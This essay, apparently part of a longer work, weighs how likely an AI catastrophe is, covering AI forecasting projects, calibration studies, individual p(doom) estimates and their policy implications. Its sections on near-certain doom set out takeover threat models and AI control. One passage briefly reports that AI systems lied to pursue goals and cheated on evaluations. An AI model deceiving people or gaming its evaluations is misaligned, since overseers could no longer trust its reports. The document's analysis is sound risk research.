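On 11 September 2026, three days after Jacob Coxon's resignation, the Forecasting Research Institute launched the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), the project that Harford describes. AIRO uses the top-scoring language model from each of the leading model families on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI ability. It started with two models from OpenAI, GPT-5.5 Pro and GPT-6 Astra, and two from Anthropic, Opus 5 and Fable 5.1.

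According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026), each model chooses its own web searches every week and submits probabilities with a short rationale and its main sources. AIRO then takes the unweighted median, which with four models is the average of the middle two. A catastrophe means the death of at least 10% of the world's population.

| Deadline | Catastrophe caused by AI | Catastrophe from any cause |
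|---|---|---|
| Within 12 months | 0.01% | 0.04% |
| By the end of 2030 | 0.47% | 1.1% |
| By the end of 2050 | 6% | 8.5% |
| By 2100 | 12.3% | 19% |

The models' forecasts of AI catastrophe by 2050 ranged from 1.5% for Opus 5 to 7.5% for GPT-6 Astra. The median was 6%, three times the 2% that the institute's expert panel had given a few months earlier. Each model's forecast of AI catastrophe by 2030 was about 1.4 times as high under the assumption that AI would improve faster over the next six months than the model had predicted.

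AIRO also includes questions about smaller harms, such as cyberattacks and incidents in which AI acts against its developers' intentions. It measures deaths, illness and economic damage on one scale, so either 100,000 deaths or $220 billion in damage would reach the same threshold. Some of the smaller harms will probably occur within a few years. If the models keep assigning 10% to harms that occur half the time, readers will have a reason to distrust their figures for larger harms too.

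Questions about smaller harms provide less evidence than their number suggests. One incident that caused $300 billion in damage would resolve every question with a lower damage threshold at once. Ten such questions might therefore amount to little more than one independent test, and it takes dozens of independent tests to tell a 5% probability from a 1% probability. The graded thresholds are more useful for showing how a forecaster thinks. If two models give similar probabilities for disasters that kill thousands but different ones for disasters that kill hundreds of millions, they assume different chances that people would stop a disaster from growing.

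#### How good are AI forecasters?

AIRO's case for listening to language models is based on their record with ordinary questions. In July 2026 an AI model matched superforecasters on ForecastBench, the institute's test of forecasts about real events. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) reports that AI agents held five of the top ten places, including first, in a forecasting tournament still running in August. He is a skilled forecaster who doubted a year earlier that they could compete, but he now works with a company that makes one of them. He thinks their great advantage is research, because they can do in half an hour what would take him a week. But he compares such tournaments to exhibition matches, and he says the agents sometimes misapply probability or rely too heavily on their own reasoning.

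None of this tests forecasts of very rare events. Real ones are scarce, so Lee, Merrill and colleagues (2026), in *ForecastBench-Sim*, simulated them. They ran 15 cities in an open-source version of the computer game SimCity, paused each city at two points, and replayed the following years 1,000 times with different random numbers. If a disaster happened in 15 of the 1,000 replays, its true probability was about 1.5%. The researchers gave 24 language models a report on each paused city and had them make forecasts.

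On 940 questions about events with a true probability of 5% or less, every model's average forecast was too high, ranging from 5% to 30% when the true average was 1.5%. The models' averages were also too high in a strategy game, ranging from 13% to 34% when the true figure was 2%. In the city game, more capable models overestimated by less.

If AIRO's models overestimate in the same way, its 6% could be several times too high. But part of the overestimation may come from how the team selected the questions. For example, a forecaster might see 100 events that look alike to her, half with a true probability of 1% and half with 19%. If she gives each event 10%, she is calibrated over the whole set, but she appears to overestimate risk tenfold if she is scored only on the 1% half. The team also had the models reason as little as their settings allowed, whereas AIRO's models do research first.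 And AIRO's 0.01% for the next 12 months shows that its models can give very small numbers.

Lee and colleagues also found an error that could make forecasts of AI risk too low. Civilisations in the strategy game grow quickly. When the models gave ranges for quantities far in the future, the outcome landed above their 75th percentile 56% of the time, when it should have done so about 25% of the time. A forecaster who underestimates fast growth in a game might do the same with AI.

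#### What nobody has tested

*The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) lists what researchers still need to find out about AI forecasters, and the list covers much of what a government would want from those forecasters.

One open problem is conditional forecasts, such as how likely a stock market crash is *if* the Democrats win an election. About a year earlier, the institute had found that AI models did much worse on these than on ordinary questions. In the more recent strategy game test, researchers revealed a fact about the game's future, and models usually changed their forecasts in the right direction but by the wrong amount. On average, these changes did not make the forecasts more accurate.

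Another problem is cause and effect. A bad economy might help the Democrats win and then continue after the election, so a correct conditional forecast would make them look responsible for it. The same could happen with AI laws. Suppose the world is equally likely to be dangerous or mild, and a strict law halves the risk in either: from 40% to 20% in the dangerous world, and from 1% to 0.5% in the mild one. Frightening accidents make the law 80% likely in the dangerous world, and it is only 20% likely in the mild one. Then

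P(catastrophe if the law passes) = 0.8 × 20% + 0.2 × 0.5% = 16.1%  
P(catastrophe if it doesn't) = 0.2 × 40% + 0.8 × 1% = 8.8%

Catastrophe is almost twice as likely when the law passes as when it doesn't, even though the law itself halves the risk. A government that asked only for the two conditional forecasts would conclude that it should reject the law. Alexander suggests that AI forecasters could deal with this by making a separate forecast for each combination of the relevant facts, a task that would exhaust a human team. Nobody has yet shown how well this works on real questions.

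Simulations allow a direct test because researchers can change one thing and replay the rest. Lee and colleagues described a simulated epidemic to models and asked them how many people would catch the disease after a vaccination campaign. All 23 models they compared took the vaccine's effect into account well enough to beat a forecast that ignored it. But only 7 of 24 models beat a standard set of textbook equations, which predate computers, when forecasting the epidemic without a vaccine.

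The last item on Alexander's list is AI. Top human and AI forecasters have kept underestimating its progress. In the summer of 2026, they gave AI only a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems, seven famous math problems that each carry a million-dollar prize, by the end of the year. AI solved one in September. AIRO thus relies on forecasters with a known weakness in forecasting AI, the subject of its questions.

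### How far should you defer?

Most people don't have the time or training to estimate the risk themselves and check their estimate against everyone's track record, so they have to decide how much to defer to others. Liam Robins, a writer in Washington, has twice published his own decision and the arithmetic behind it.

In *My P(doom) is 2.76%. Here's Why* (June 2025), Robins worked through eleven claims, such as "AGI isn't coming soon", that Liron Shapira, who hosts a debate show about AI doom, had listed as ways to reject it. Robins's own arguments led to 30.63%, which seemed too high to him, so he multiplied it by three discount factors to get 2.76%. He used 0.75 because past predictions of doom had failed, 0.2 because he thought superforecasters put the risk at 0.12%, and 0.6 because AI developers and governments didn't seem worried.

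30.63% × 0.75 × 0.2 × 0.6 = 2.76%

Robins's 2026 post gives his earlier result as 3.38% because he had revised it. Shapira's show notes list the 2025 post under the title *My P(doom) is 3.38%*, last updated on 23 June 2025, eleven days after publication. Robins had raised his own-model estimate to 37.5%, which the same three discounts reduce to 3.38%.

Robins called the discounts Bayes factors, but a Bayes factor multiplies odds, not probabilities. A probability of 37.5% means odds of 0.6 to 1, and multiplying those odds by the three discounts gives 0.054 to 1, or about 5.1%. A commenter also noticed that his method can't give an estimate above 9%, even if his own arguments had made doom certain. The discounts overlap too, since superforecasters presumably know that past prophets of doom were wrong and that AI companies are pressing ahead.

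The 0.12% was a poor figure to defer to. It came from the sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 study, whom the organisers had picked for their scepticism, and it was lower than the 2022 superforecasters' median for extinction alone. Peter Wildeford, who took part in the 2023 study, commented that the study had run just after GPT-4's release and that the sceptics would probably give higher numbers now.

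### From 3% to 17%

By August 2026 Robins had changed his method. Robins (2026), in *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why*, gives an own-model estimate of 42.22%. He had become more doubtful that intelligence brings moral goodness, and more hopeful that people would notice a dangerous AI and stop it, because recent accidents had made companies and officials pay attention. He dropped the discount for past predictions of doom, arguing that they came mostly from people with no expertise. He also dropped the one for developers and officials, who were no longer silent. For superforecasters he now used a weighted average, with 60% of the weight on their median of 0.88% for an AI catastrophe by 2050:

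0.6 × 0.88% + 0.4 × 42.22% = 17.42%

If Robins had kept the old discounts, the new estimate from his own model would have been 3.8%. New evidence about AI therefore accounts for about 0.4 points of the rise from 3.38%, and the new method accounts for the other 13.6. Robins acknowledges that most of the change came from the method, but a reader who saw only the two titles would attribute the fivefold increase to a year of news.

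He also says that the 60% is largely arbitrary and that he could have adjusted his estimate on a log scale. The table shows what he would have reported with other weights, or if he had averaged log odds.

| Weight on superforecasters | Plain weighted average | Weighted average of log odds |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 25.7% | 11.1% |
| 60% | 17.4% | 4.9% |
| 80% | 9.1% | 2.1% |
| 90% | 5.0% | 1.4% |

The estimates in this table range from 1.4% to 25.7%, even though they all come from the same two opinions about AI. Those opinions also answer slightly different questions. The superforecasters were forecasting the death of a tenth of humanity by 2050, while Robins's own figure also covers futures in which an AI enslaves people without killing them.

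Robins says he would have given superforecasters 80% a year earlier, and he mentions the olympiad as a reason to trust them less. Going from 80% to 60% lowers the odds in their favour from 4:1 to 1.5:1, a factor of about 2.7. The olympiad result favoured the domain experts over the superforecasters by 3.7:1, so his cut is a reasonable size for someone who would have forecast as well as the experts. But Robins hasn't shown that he would have. The superforecasters' mistakes don't make his own guesses any better, and in 2025 he wrote that he was out of his depth on many points.

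He could also have deferred to different people about different parts of the question. Superforecasters have a poor record on AI progress but a good one on politics and other ordinary events, so someone could ignore their doubts about when powerful AI will arrive and accept their view of what would follow. But that means trusting them on how humanity would cope with machines as capable as humans, and nobody has a track record on that.

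## Is 2% or 5% a reasonable estimate?

Nobody has a track record of predicting AI catastrophe, so we can only judge a low estimate by examining the reasoning behind it. People often ask whether 2% or 5% is a "sane" figure. They may be asking whether a careful person could believe it given the evidence, or whether a careful person could accept a risk of that size.

### A sane belief and a sane risk

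An engineer may estimate that an old ferry has a 5% chance of sinking next year. Her estimate can be reasonable, but the ferry should still stay in port because that risk is too high.

The best-known 2% figure in the AI debate was originally a risk that someone might accept, but readers mistook it for a forecast. In his February 2023 blog post *Should GPT exist?*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson defined a person's "Faust parameter" as the highest chance of existential catastrophe they would accept so that everyone could learn the answers to humanity's greatest questions. He wrote that his own might be as high as 0.02, or 2%. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz then asked him why he thought the chance of catastrophe was "merely" 2%.

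In *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, posted in March, Aaronson pointed out that he had never said so. He then gave an actual estimate, also about 2%, of the chance that the race to build generative AI will play "a central causal role" in human extinction. He thought the race was at least as likely to play such a role in saving humanity. By December, in *On being wrong about AI*, he was applying the 2% only to the classic scenario in which an AI with a pointless goal, such as making paperclips, destroys everyone. He gave a much higher probability to an existential catastrophe that involves AI in some way.

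He also joked that he had reached 2% by a "rigorous Bayesian methodology". His friends who worry about AI might consider 50% sane, and his other friends might consider 0.1% sane, so he took the geometric mean to make both groups sneer at him equally. The geometric mean is 2.2%, while the ordinary average is 25%.

The philosopher Will MacAskill gives a low estimate and considers the risk unacceptable. In 2025 he criticized Yudkowsky and Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and Rob Bensinger's *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* treated him as not very worried. MacAskill answered in a comment that the risk of an AI takeover is "high, but not extremely high (e.g. 1%-40%)", and that his own range for existential risk from AI is 1% to 10%. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, told Bensinger that MacAskill's view was roughly a 5% chance of takeover,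 "which is a bad and overly large number". Bensinger admitted he had thought MacAskill might mean a chance of one in 10,000 when he called the risk "enormously important".

Other critics of the book hold similar views. One critic, whose objections appear in *Contra Collier on IABIED*, denies that the book has shown that everyone will die, but would agree that the chance is unacceptably high. Harms disputes the 2.6% estimate in Bentham's Bulldog's review, but praised the review for a mood he usually finds missing among sceptics.

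The word "conservative" has the same two meanings. In Yudkowsky's 2001 example of a toll bridge, someone forecasting its income conservatively assumes half the expected traffic, while a conservative engineer assumes ten times the expected traffic, most of it heavy trucks. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, many people, including some epidemiologists, didn't recommend masks because, they said, there was no good evidence that masks helped. They were cautious about what to believe but not about the virus. Similarly, an AI researcher who gives a low estimate because she distrusts dramatic predictions is being cautious only about what she believes.

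### How a belief can fail

A person's p(doom) can contradict their other beliefs. Suppose someone thinks superintelligence has an 80% chance of arriving this century and existential catastrophe from AI has a 2% chance. She must then be at least 97.5% sure that humanity would avoid catastrophe if superintelligence arrived, because a conditional risk above 2.5% would push her total above 2%. If she also thinks that nobody knows how to control such a system and that the companies building it are reckless, she needs to explain why she is so confident.

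Bensinger uses a similar argument against low estimates. He suggests that a race to superintelligence ends well only if several optimistic claims are all true, and it seems hard to be more than 90% confident that they all are. That would leave at least a 10% chance of ruin. But humanity might survive even if one of the claims is false, and the 10% applies only if everyone races. The argument still shows what someone with a low estimate has to defend.

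An estimate may also fail to respond to evidence. In a 2009 conversation with Yudkowsky, Aaronson said that for all he knew, superhuman AI was thousands of years away. He now thinks he was wrong to demand proof from people who predicted dramatic change but not from people who predicted that things would stay the same. Someone who gave 2% in 2009 because such AI seemed centuries away would need new reasons for optimism to justify still giving 2% now that it seems closer.

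Pessimists have surprises to account for too. According to Aaronson, Yudkowsky seems to have expected powerful AI to come from a revolutionary discovery, but it came from making neural networks larger. Arguments about one kind of AI may not apply to another, so a 95% estimate that didn't change when the technology did is also suspicious.

A reasonable person should be able to explain why other informed people disagree with her. Gowers describes debates like this one as having layers. The bottom layer is the objections people think of when they first hear about the subject, the next is the standard replies, then come the answers to those replies, and so on. In a conversation with Yudkowsky recorded in January 2025, Gowers mainly argued that AI would need to have wants before it could want to kill us. He now places his arguments from that time in the bottom layer. Someone whose 2% estimate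 depends on such an objection hasn't done enough to justify it, even if the estimate happens to be good.

She doesn't have to win the debate. She might argue, for example, that people who find AI doom absurd rarely spend years refuting it, so the published case for doom would be longer and more polished than the case against it even if doom were unlikely. This is a fair reason to give less weight to the number of arguments on each side, but it doesn't answer any particular argument. Worried people also have to explain why the sceptics in the 2023 study hardly changed their minds.

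People with extreme views have the hardest time explaining disagreement. Suppose two people are equally well informed, but one is 99.9% sure that AI will cause a catastrophe and the other is 99.9% sure that it won't. If each considers the other just as likely to have reasoned well, they should both move to 50%. To remain even 99% sure of a catastrophe, the pessimist would have to be about 99% sure that she is the one who reasoned well.

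### The chance that the argument is wrong

A person can also be more confident than her arguments allow. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg gave a formula for this in *Probing the Improbable* (2010). If X is a catastrophe and A is the claim that somebody's argument about it is sound, then

P(X) = P(X if A) × P(A) + P(X if not A) × P(not A)

Suppose an argument puts the risk at one in a million. There is a 1% chance that the argument contains a serious mistake, and if it does, the risk is 5%. The overall risk is then

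0.0001% × 99% + 5% × 1% ≈ 0.05%

This is about one in 2,000, or 500 times the argument's own figure. Almost all of it comes from the chance that the argument is wrong, so an argument that put the risk at one in a billion would give nearly the same total.

People often underestimate how likely they are to be wrong. In experiments with true-or-false questions, people who gave themselves a one-in-a-million chance of being wrong were wrong about 5% of the time. A tiny probability can still be reasonable if you understand the process behind it. You can safely say that a ticket in a lottery with a million tickets has a one-in-a-million chance of winning, because you know how the lottery works. Tiny probabilities become dangerous when you trust a model that doesn't fit. In August 2007, the finance chief of the investment bank Goldman Sachs said that the bank had seen market moves of 25 standard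 deviations several days in a row. If prices followed a bell curve, even one such day should come only about once in 10¹³⁵ years, so the sensible conclusion was that they didn't follow one.

The next table applies the formula to four arguments.

| Risk if the argument is sound | Chance that it is wrong | Risk if it is wrong | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001% | 1% | 5% | 0.05% |
| 0.0001% | 20% | 10% | 2% |
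| 5% | 20% | 10% | 6% |
| 99% | 20% | 10% | 81% |

Someone can therefore believe she has an excellent argument for safety and still reach 2% by giving the argument a one-in-five chance of being wrong. The same doubt lowers a near-certain pessimist's estimate from 99% to 81%, but barely changes an estimate of 5%.

Under this formula, the most confident estimates are the hardest to justify. The AI safety scientist Roman Yampolskiy has put the chance of doom at 99.99%, according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026). Suppose doom is certain if his argument is sound and 50% likely if it isn't. To reach 99.99%, he would have to put the chance that his argument is unsound at no more than one in 5,000.

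The formula doesn't provide the risk if the argument fails. In the first row of the table, using 0.1% instead of 5% for that risk would give a total of about 0.001%. To choose between 0.1% and 5%, a person has to decide what to believe about AI without the argument.

### Figures far below 1%

Yann LeCun, who used to lead AI research at Meta and now runs his own company, is one of the most prominent scientists to dismiss the danger. In a May 2026 Axios article, *AI godfather Yann LeCun's blunt advice for the AI age*, he calls fears of extinction wrong and "extremely destructive", and says they are making some high school students depressed. That may be a good reason to speak carefully to teenagers, but it doesn't make the fears false.

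LeCun has a better argument about how AI works. He has long argued that intelligence doesn't bring a desire to dominate, and that engineers will build safeguards into AI, much as they gradually made jet engines reliable. If he is right, the usual story of an AI seizing power is much less convincing. But his argument is about machines that nobody has built yet, and it doesn't cover people who use AI as a weapon. It could support a low estimate, but hardly one as low as one in a million.

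He doesn't give a number. In September 2026 he told Axios that any guess is a wild one, but that doom is "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". Someone who puts the chance of nuclear holocaust at 10% could agree and put AI doom at 1%, but someone who puts nuclear holocaust at 1% would have to put AI doom well below that.

*On the Reasonableness of Low Probabilities in Scaled Systems*, an essay in the newsletter From the New World, gives a more general defence of tiny probabilities. It objects to the idea that past disasters imply at least a 1% or 5% chance of one many times larger, and argues that probabilities in large systems are often very close to 0 or 1. For example, the chance of 20 heads in 20 coin tosses is less than one in a million, and the chance of 40 in 40 is less than one in a trillion.

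He finds the same pattern in more complicated systems, such as random networks. In a random network of a million points, a round trip that visits every point exactly once almost never exists if there are 7 million links, but almost always exists if there are 11 million. He also cites real-world evidence from economic history, saying that every earlier scientific or industrial revolution ran into diminishing returns long before it produced anything like superintelligence.

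He is right that 1% is not a minimum for every imaginable disaster. But the coin example works only because we know the coin is fair. If there is a 1% chance that it has heads on both sides, the chance of 40 heads is about 1%, not one in a trillion. The network example doesn't support his argument much either, because probabilities near 1 are as common in the networks as probabilities near 0. If you don't know whether a network has 7 million links or 11 million, the probability you give to the round trip existing should be about the same as the probability you give to the network having 11 million links. Someone who is unsure whether AI development is on the safe or the dangerous side of such a threshold should likewise give an intermediate figure.

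The historical pattern is better evidence, but there are too few cases for extreme confidence. Laplace's standard rule of thumb gives a one-in-(n + 2) chance that a pattern will break after holding n times. If a dozen technological revolutions had all stalled, the chance that the next one won't would be one in fourteen. The rule is crude, and an AI revolution that didn't stall might still be harmless. But a dozen cases can't justify 99.99% confidence without a strong theory of why technologies stall.

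The essay's author also answers an objection from the AI safety researcher Neel Nanda, who argues that people can make mistakes in thinking about a system, however large it is. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg put the same point into a formula. The essay's author replies that overturning historical patterns and mathematical models takes contrary evidence or a definite flaw in the method. He thinks Nanda's argument is better suited to religious questions, and suspects that people who apply it to AI have a theological motive. Even if they did, a model would be just as likely to be wrong, and someone deciding how far to trust it has to allow for flaws that nobody has found yet.

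A reader of the essay gave a better reason for staying at a low percentage. She adds up small probabilities for several specific dangers, such as an AI that learns the wrong goal in training or a person who deliberately builds a destructive one, instead of starting from a minimum of 1%. She also wondered whether she had good reasons for each probability or merely disliked saying zero. She was right to question this, because a long enough list of dangers can produce almost any total.

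### Near-certain doom

Yudkowsky and Soares think a low estimate usually means that someone has not followed the argument through. They argue that developers can train a system until it behaves well, but don't choose the goals it ends up with. A superintelligence with almost any goals would have reasons to take resources that people need, and would be able to take them. People normally learn to control a dangerous technology from its failures, but nobody would survive this one.

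Lawfare finds that their case for near-certain doom depends on three questions they don't settle: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would defeat humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds a superhuman system.

The last of these matters a great deal to MacAskill. Researchers might use AI systems of roughly human ability to help with alignment, or gain time by controlling or making deals with systems they don't trust. Bensinger's side replies that such work is insufficient, not that it is irrelevant. MacAskill asks how anyone can be so sure of that. The critic in *Contra Collier on IABIED* has much the same complaint, that the book presents reasons why current methods might fail as reasons why they must fail.

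These objections don't rule out a high estimate. Someone who found the book's argument very strong, but thought it had a one-in-five chance of being wrong, could reasonably put the probability of catastrophe in a world with superintelligence at about 80%, but not at 99%. In his 2025 review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Scott Alexander recalls asking the Machine Intelligence Research Institute what it could offer a donor that other organisations couldn't. Its answer was "moral clarity". He writes that most people in AI safety, including him, are uncertain and confused. Moral clarity about what people should do is valuable in a campaign, but it can't make the forecast more certain.

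### Where should the argument start?

A person's prior is her credence before she considers the evidence. Evidence multiplies the odds she started with, so her final credence depends on her prior. The table shows the final credences of people with different priors who accept the same evidence, first if it favours catastrophe by 10 to 1 and then if it favours safety by 10 to 1.

| Prior | After evidence for catastrophe | After evidence for safety |
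|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 0.01% |
| 1% | 9% | 0.1% |
| 10% | 53% | 1.1% |
| 50% | 91% | 9% |

Two people who agree about all the evidence can therefore end up at 1% and 91%. Priors matter less where the evidence is strong. Climate scientists can test their models against records of past temperatures, so even people who started with very different estimates should end up fairly close together. The evidence about AI catastrophe consists mostly of analogies, abstract arguments and the behaviour of weaker systems, so a person's final estimate can remain close to their prior.

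Sceptics tend to start with an estimate near zero and expect others to persuade them to raise it. They have a good reason, since people could claim that any number of things will kill everyone, and almost all such claims must be false, so an arbitrary one deserves hardly any credence. But the claim about AI is less arbitrary, because several companies are trying to build systems that surpass people at almost everything, and humans' power over other species seems to come largely from intelligence. How much these facts should raise the starting estimate is a matter of judgement.

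Some people worried about AI catastrophe start with a probability near 50% and expect others to persuade them to lower it. They may ask how the world would look different if AI were *not* going to kill everyone. In asking this, they assume that doom is the likely outcome until somebody finds evidence against it.

An even chance favours neither side, but it isn't neutral, because it depends on how a person divides up the possibilities, as the forecaster's nine scenarios and ninety variants showed. The same problem arises when the unknown is a quantity, which nobody has to divide into scenarios. Suppose catastrophe happens if alignment takes longer to solve than the time available. You know only that the time needed is between a tenth of the time available and ten times as much, and you want to treat all the possibilities equally.

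If you spread your credence evenly over *time needed divided by time available*, which runs from 0.1 to 10, catastrophe covers the values from 1 to 10, or 91% of the range. You could just as well spread it evenly over *time available divided by time needed*, which also runs from 0.1 to 10. Catastrophe then covers only the values from 0.1 to 1, or 9% of the range. If you spread your credence evenly over the logarithm of either ratio, you get 50%. All three calculations use the same information and spread credence evenly over some quantity, so ignorance alone gives you no reason to prefer one answer to the others.

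Deciding who has the burden of proof doesn't show whether 2% or 5% is reasonable either. A government could require companies to show that their systems are safe, or require regulators to show that the systems are dangerous, but neither rule would be a reason to change anyone's p(doom).

Estimates of 2% and 5% don't require an unusual prior. Someone who starts at 1% reaches them with evidence of about 2 to 1 or 5 to 1 in favour of catastrophe. Someone who starts at 10% gets to 5% with evidence of about 2 to 1 in favour of safety, and to 2% with about 5 to 1. But someone who starts at 50% needs evidence of 19 to 1 in favour of safety to reach 5%, and 49 to 1 to reach 2%. It is hard to get evidence that strong from analogies and abstract arguments. This is why people who start at 50% often don't find low estimates credible, even when they agree about most of the facts with people who give them.

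### Reasons for a low single-digit estimate

Aaronson's estimate is low mainly because he thinks it would take some effort to produce a brilliant machine that cared only about something like paperclips. Pessimists usually assume the orthogonality thesis, which holds that any level of intelligence can go together with any goal. Aaronson accepts that such a machine is possible, but he argues that education has on the whole improved people's goals as well as their abilities, and that the more moral side won the Second World War partly because it attracted the better scientists. He also thinks that AI may remain a tool, or may have several changeable goals.

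The war is weak evidence because Stalin's Soviet Union was also on the winning side, and because humans share an evolved nature that machines lack. The possibility that AIs could be tools or have changeable goals is a better reason to doubt that doom is nearly certain. But none of these considerations is precise enough to distinguish 2% from 10%, as Aaronson acknowledges. He writes that the best he could do might be to base his estimate on other subjective probabilities, which would themselves rest on made-up numbers.

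His 2% is also out of date, because he has since changed his mind. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 post about the book of the same name, Aaronson says he is still "not nearly as confident" of doom as the book's authors. He doubts, for instance, that an AI could cover the Earth with self-replicating machines within days without meeting practical obstacles. But by then AI systems had lied to people in pursuit of a goal and cheated on their evaluations, as Yudkowsky had warned, and Aaronson argues that anyone who cares about evidence should move towards Yudkowsky's view. He wants governments to be more cautious, but he gives no new number.

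MacAskill's estimate has remained low. In a 2022 book he put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI this century at about 3%, and in 2025 he put existential risk from AI at 1% to 10%. His estimate is low partly because he expects that once AI can do all AI research by itself, one year will bring only about three to five years of progress at the current rate. Some of the people he disagrees with expect ten years' worth or more. He gives these larger jumps a 10% to 20% chance, and says he could easily change his mind.

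An example with invented risks shows how much this matters. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 30% if there is a very large jump and 2% if there isn't. Someone who gives the large jump a 15% chance gets

15% × 30% + 85% × 2% = 6.2%

Someone who gives it a 60% chance gets 18.8%, even though she agrees with MacAskill about how dangerous each kind of progress would be. Evidence can change a low estimate of this kind. If AI research speeds up much more than MacAskill expects, he has a clear reason to raise his.

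### Which numbers can a reasonable person hold?

A one-in-a-million estimate of existential catastrophe from AI this century fails these tests. If the risk is 5% when the argument for safety is wrong, the estimate requires less than a one-in-50,000 chance that the argument is wrong, and no argument about an unbuilt technology deserves that much trust. An estimate of 0.1% requires that chance to be below 2%, which is hard to defend. Someone with a very low prior might still be able to defend 0.1%, because she would put the risk at much less than 5% even if her argument were wrong.

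At the other extreme, an estimate of 99.99% is unreasonable for the same reason as one in a million, and 99% is little better. If the risk is 10% when the argument for doom is wrong, someone who estimates 99% can allow at most about a 1% chance that the argument is wrong, even if doom is certain when it is right. Someone who estimates 95% can allow at most about 5.6%. An estimate of 95% is therefore still very confident for a claim that many informed people reject after studying it.

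The remaining range is from a few tenths of a percent to about 90%. Both 2% and 5% are well inside it, as are the medians from most of the surveys, but so are 20% and 50%. The evidence doesn't justify calling 5% an absurdly high or absurdly low estimate, though a 5% chance of catastrophe may still be an insane risk to take.

A person's estimate has to fit her other beliefs, so she can't choose freely from this range. If she expects superintelligence within twenty years and sees no workable plan for controlling it, 2% is unreasonably low. An estimate of 50% for this century would be hard to justify if she expects superintelligence to take centuries.

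The limits of a reasonable estimate also depend on the deadline. The *2026 International AI Safety Report*, cited by Axios, found that AI systems at the time were not capable of causing humanity to lose control. An estimate of 0.01% for the next twelve months can therefore be reasonable, even from someone who estimates 20% for the rest of the century.

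## Does it matter for action whether the risk is 2%, 5% or 20%?

A careful person could hold any of these estimates, and nobody is likely to settle soon which is right. How much the difference matters depends on the decision.

In 2026 Jacob Tsimerman, co-author of the taxonomy of AI catastrophes, won a Fields Medal and immediately announced that he was giving up mathematical research to work on AI safety. He later set up an institute for mathematicians who want to do the same. Gowers joined its advisory panel, although he was less worried than Tsimerman and didn't know how worried he ought to be. He reasons that if mathematicians could reduce the chance of extinction by 0.1%, they would save over eight million lives in expectation.

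An expected value is the size of an outcome multiplied by its probability. Gowers means a reduction of 0.1 percentage points, and 0.1% of about 8 billion people is 8 million. The result is the same whether the risk falls from 2% to 1.9% or from 20% to 19.9%.

The size of the risk matters when a measure removes a fixed share of it. Halving a 2% risk saves 80 million expected lives, halving a 5% risk saves 200 million, and halving a 20% risk saves 800 million. All three numbers are enormous, so a measure that cost almost nothing would be worth taking in every case. But most measures have costs, and some carry risks of their own.

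### When the number changes the choice

Suppose three measures would each halve the risk. Outside testing of AI systems has costs as bad as losing 1 million lives. A strict treaty brings a 1.5% risk of a war that kills everyone, or 120 million expected deaths. A long halt delays new medicines and costs 500 million lives. These numbers are invented, but they show how the choice works. A measure is worthwhile if

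share of the risk removed × p(doom) × 8 billion > cost in lives

| Measure | Worthwhile if the risk is above | Net lives saved at 2% | At 5% | At 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | 0.025% | 79 million | 199 million | 799 million |
| Treaty | 3% | −40 million | 80 million | 680 million |
| Long halt | 12.5% | −420 million | −300 million | 300 million |

Someone who puts the risk at 2% should support only the testing, someone at 5% should also support the treaty, and someone at 20% should support the halt as well. People who disagree about the risk can therefore agree on testing while they argue about a halt.

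The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz sorts people into about five groups by their p(doom), and he thinks the wise response is mostly the same throughout the group that runs from 10% to 90%. He calls this range the Leike Zone, after Jan Leike, who gave it as his own estimate and once co-led OpenAI's work on aligning superintelligence. The table roughly supports Mowshowitz's claim, since all three measures are worthwhile anywhere from 12.5% to 90%. But 2% and 5% lie outside the zone, so his claim is no reason to ignore the difference between 5% and 20%.

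Estimates that are further apart often go with different policies. When the physicist Max Tegmark and the policy analyst Dean Ball debated AI, one gave a p(doom) above 90% and the other below 0.1%. In *My AI Vibes are Shifting*, a writer whose estimate has fallen from about 5% to about 1% still calls AI a very serious issue, but wants to focus on understanding it and not necessarily push for a slowdown in the next two years. MacAskill, however, recommends the same approach across his whole range of 1% to 40% for an AI takeover. He wants people to push on many measures that each help a little, including ways to slow the most rapid progress.

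### How long a delay is worth

The case for a long halt depends on the size of the risk more than the case for most policies does, because a halt does more harm the longer it lasts. About 170,000 people die each day, or 62 million a year. If superintelligence would end all these deaths, each year of delay would lead to up to 62 million deaths that it could have prevented. On this crude count, halving a 2% risk would justify a delay of about 1.3 years, halving a 5% risk 3.2 years, and halving a 20% risk almost 13 years.

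Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, makes a more careful calculation. He rejects the comparison of AI development with Russian roulette and prefers to compare it with risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. He assumes that a successful superintelligence would keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, which would raise this to about 1,400 years. If the only choice were between launching it now and never launching it, people would gain years on average as long as

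(1 − risk) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any risk below 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%.

A third option is to wait, which gives researchers time to make AI safer. The next table, from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, shows how long people should wait if they want to live as long as possible on average.

| Share of the remaining risk that safety work removes each year | Initial risk 1% | 5% | 20% | 50% |
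|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | no wait | no wait | no wait | no wait |
| 10% | no wait | no wait | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| 50% | no wait | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |
| 90% | no wait | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years |

In this model, someone with 40 years left has about a 2.5% chance of dying in any given year. Waiting is worthwhile only while safety work lowers the risk of a failed launch by at least roughly that much each year. If researchers remove a tenth of the risk each year, the first year of waiting lowers a 5% risk by only half a percentage point, but a 50% risk by five points.

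The difference between a 5% and a 20% risk can therefore change the best delay by up to about two years, and the speed of safety research matters about as much. The best delay also depends on how much people value future years. If they give each year 3% less weight than the one before, the best delay for a 50% risk that falls by 1% a year rises from zero to 29 years. At that slow rate of progress, it remains zero for risks of 20% or less.

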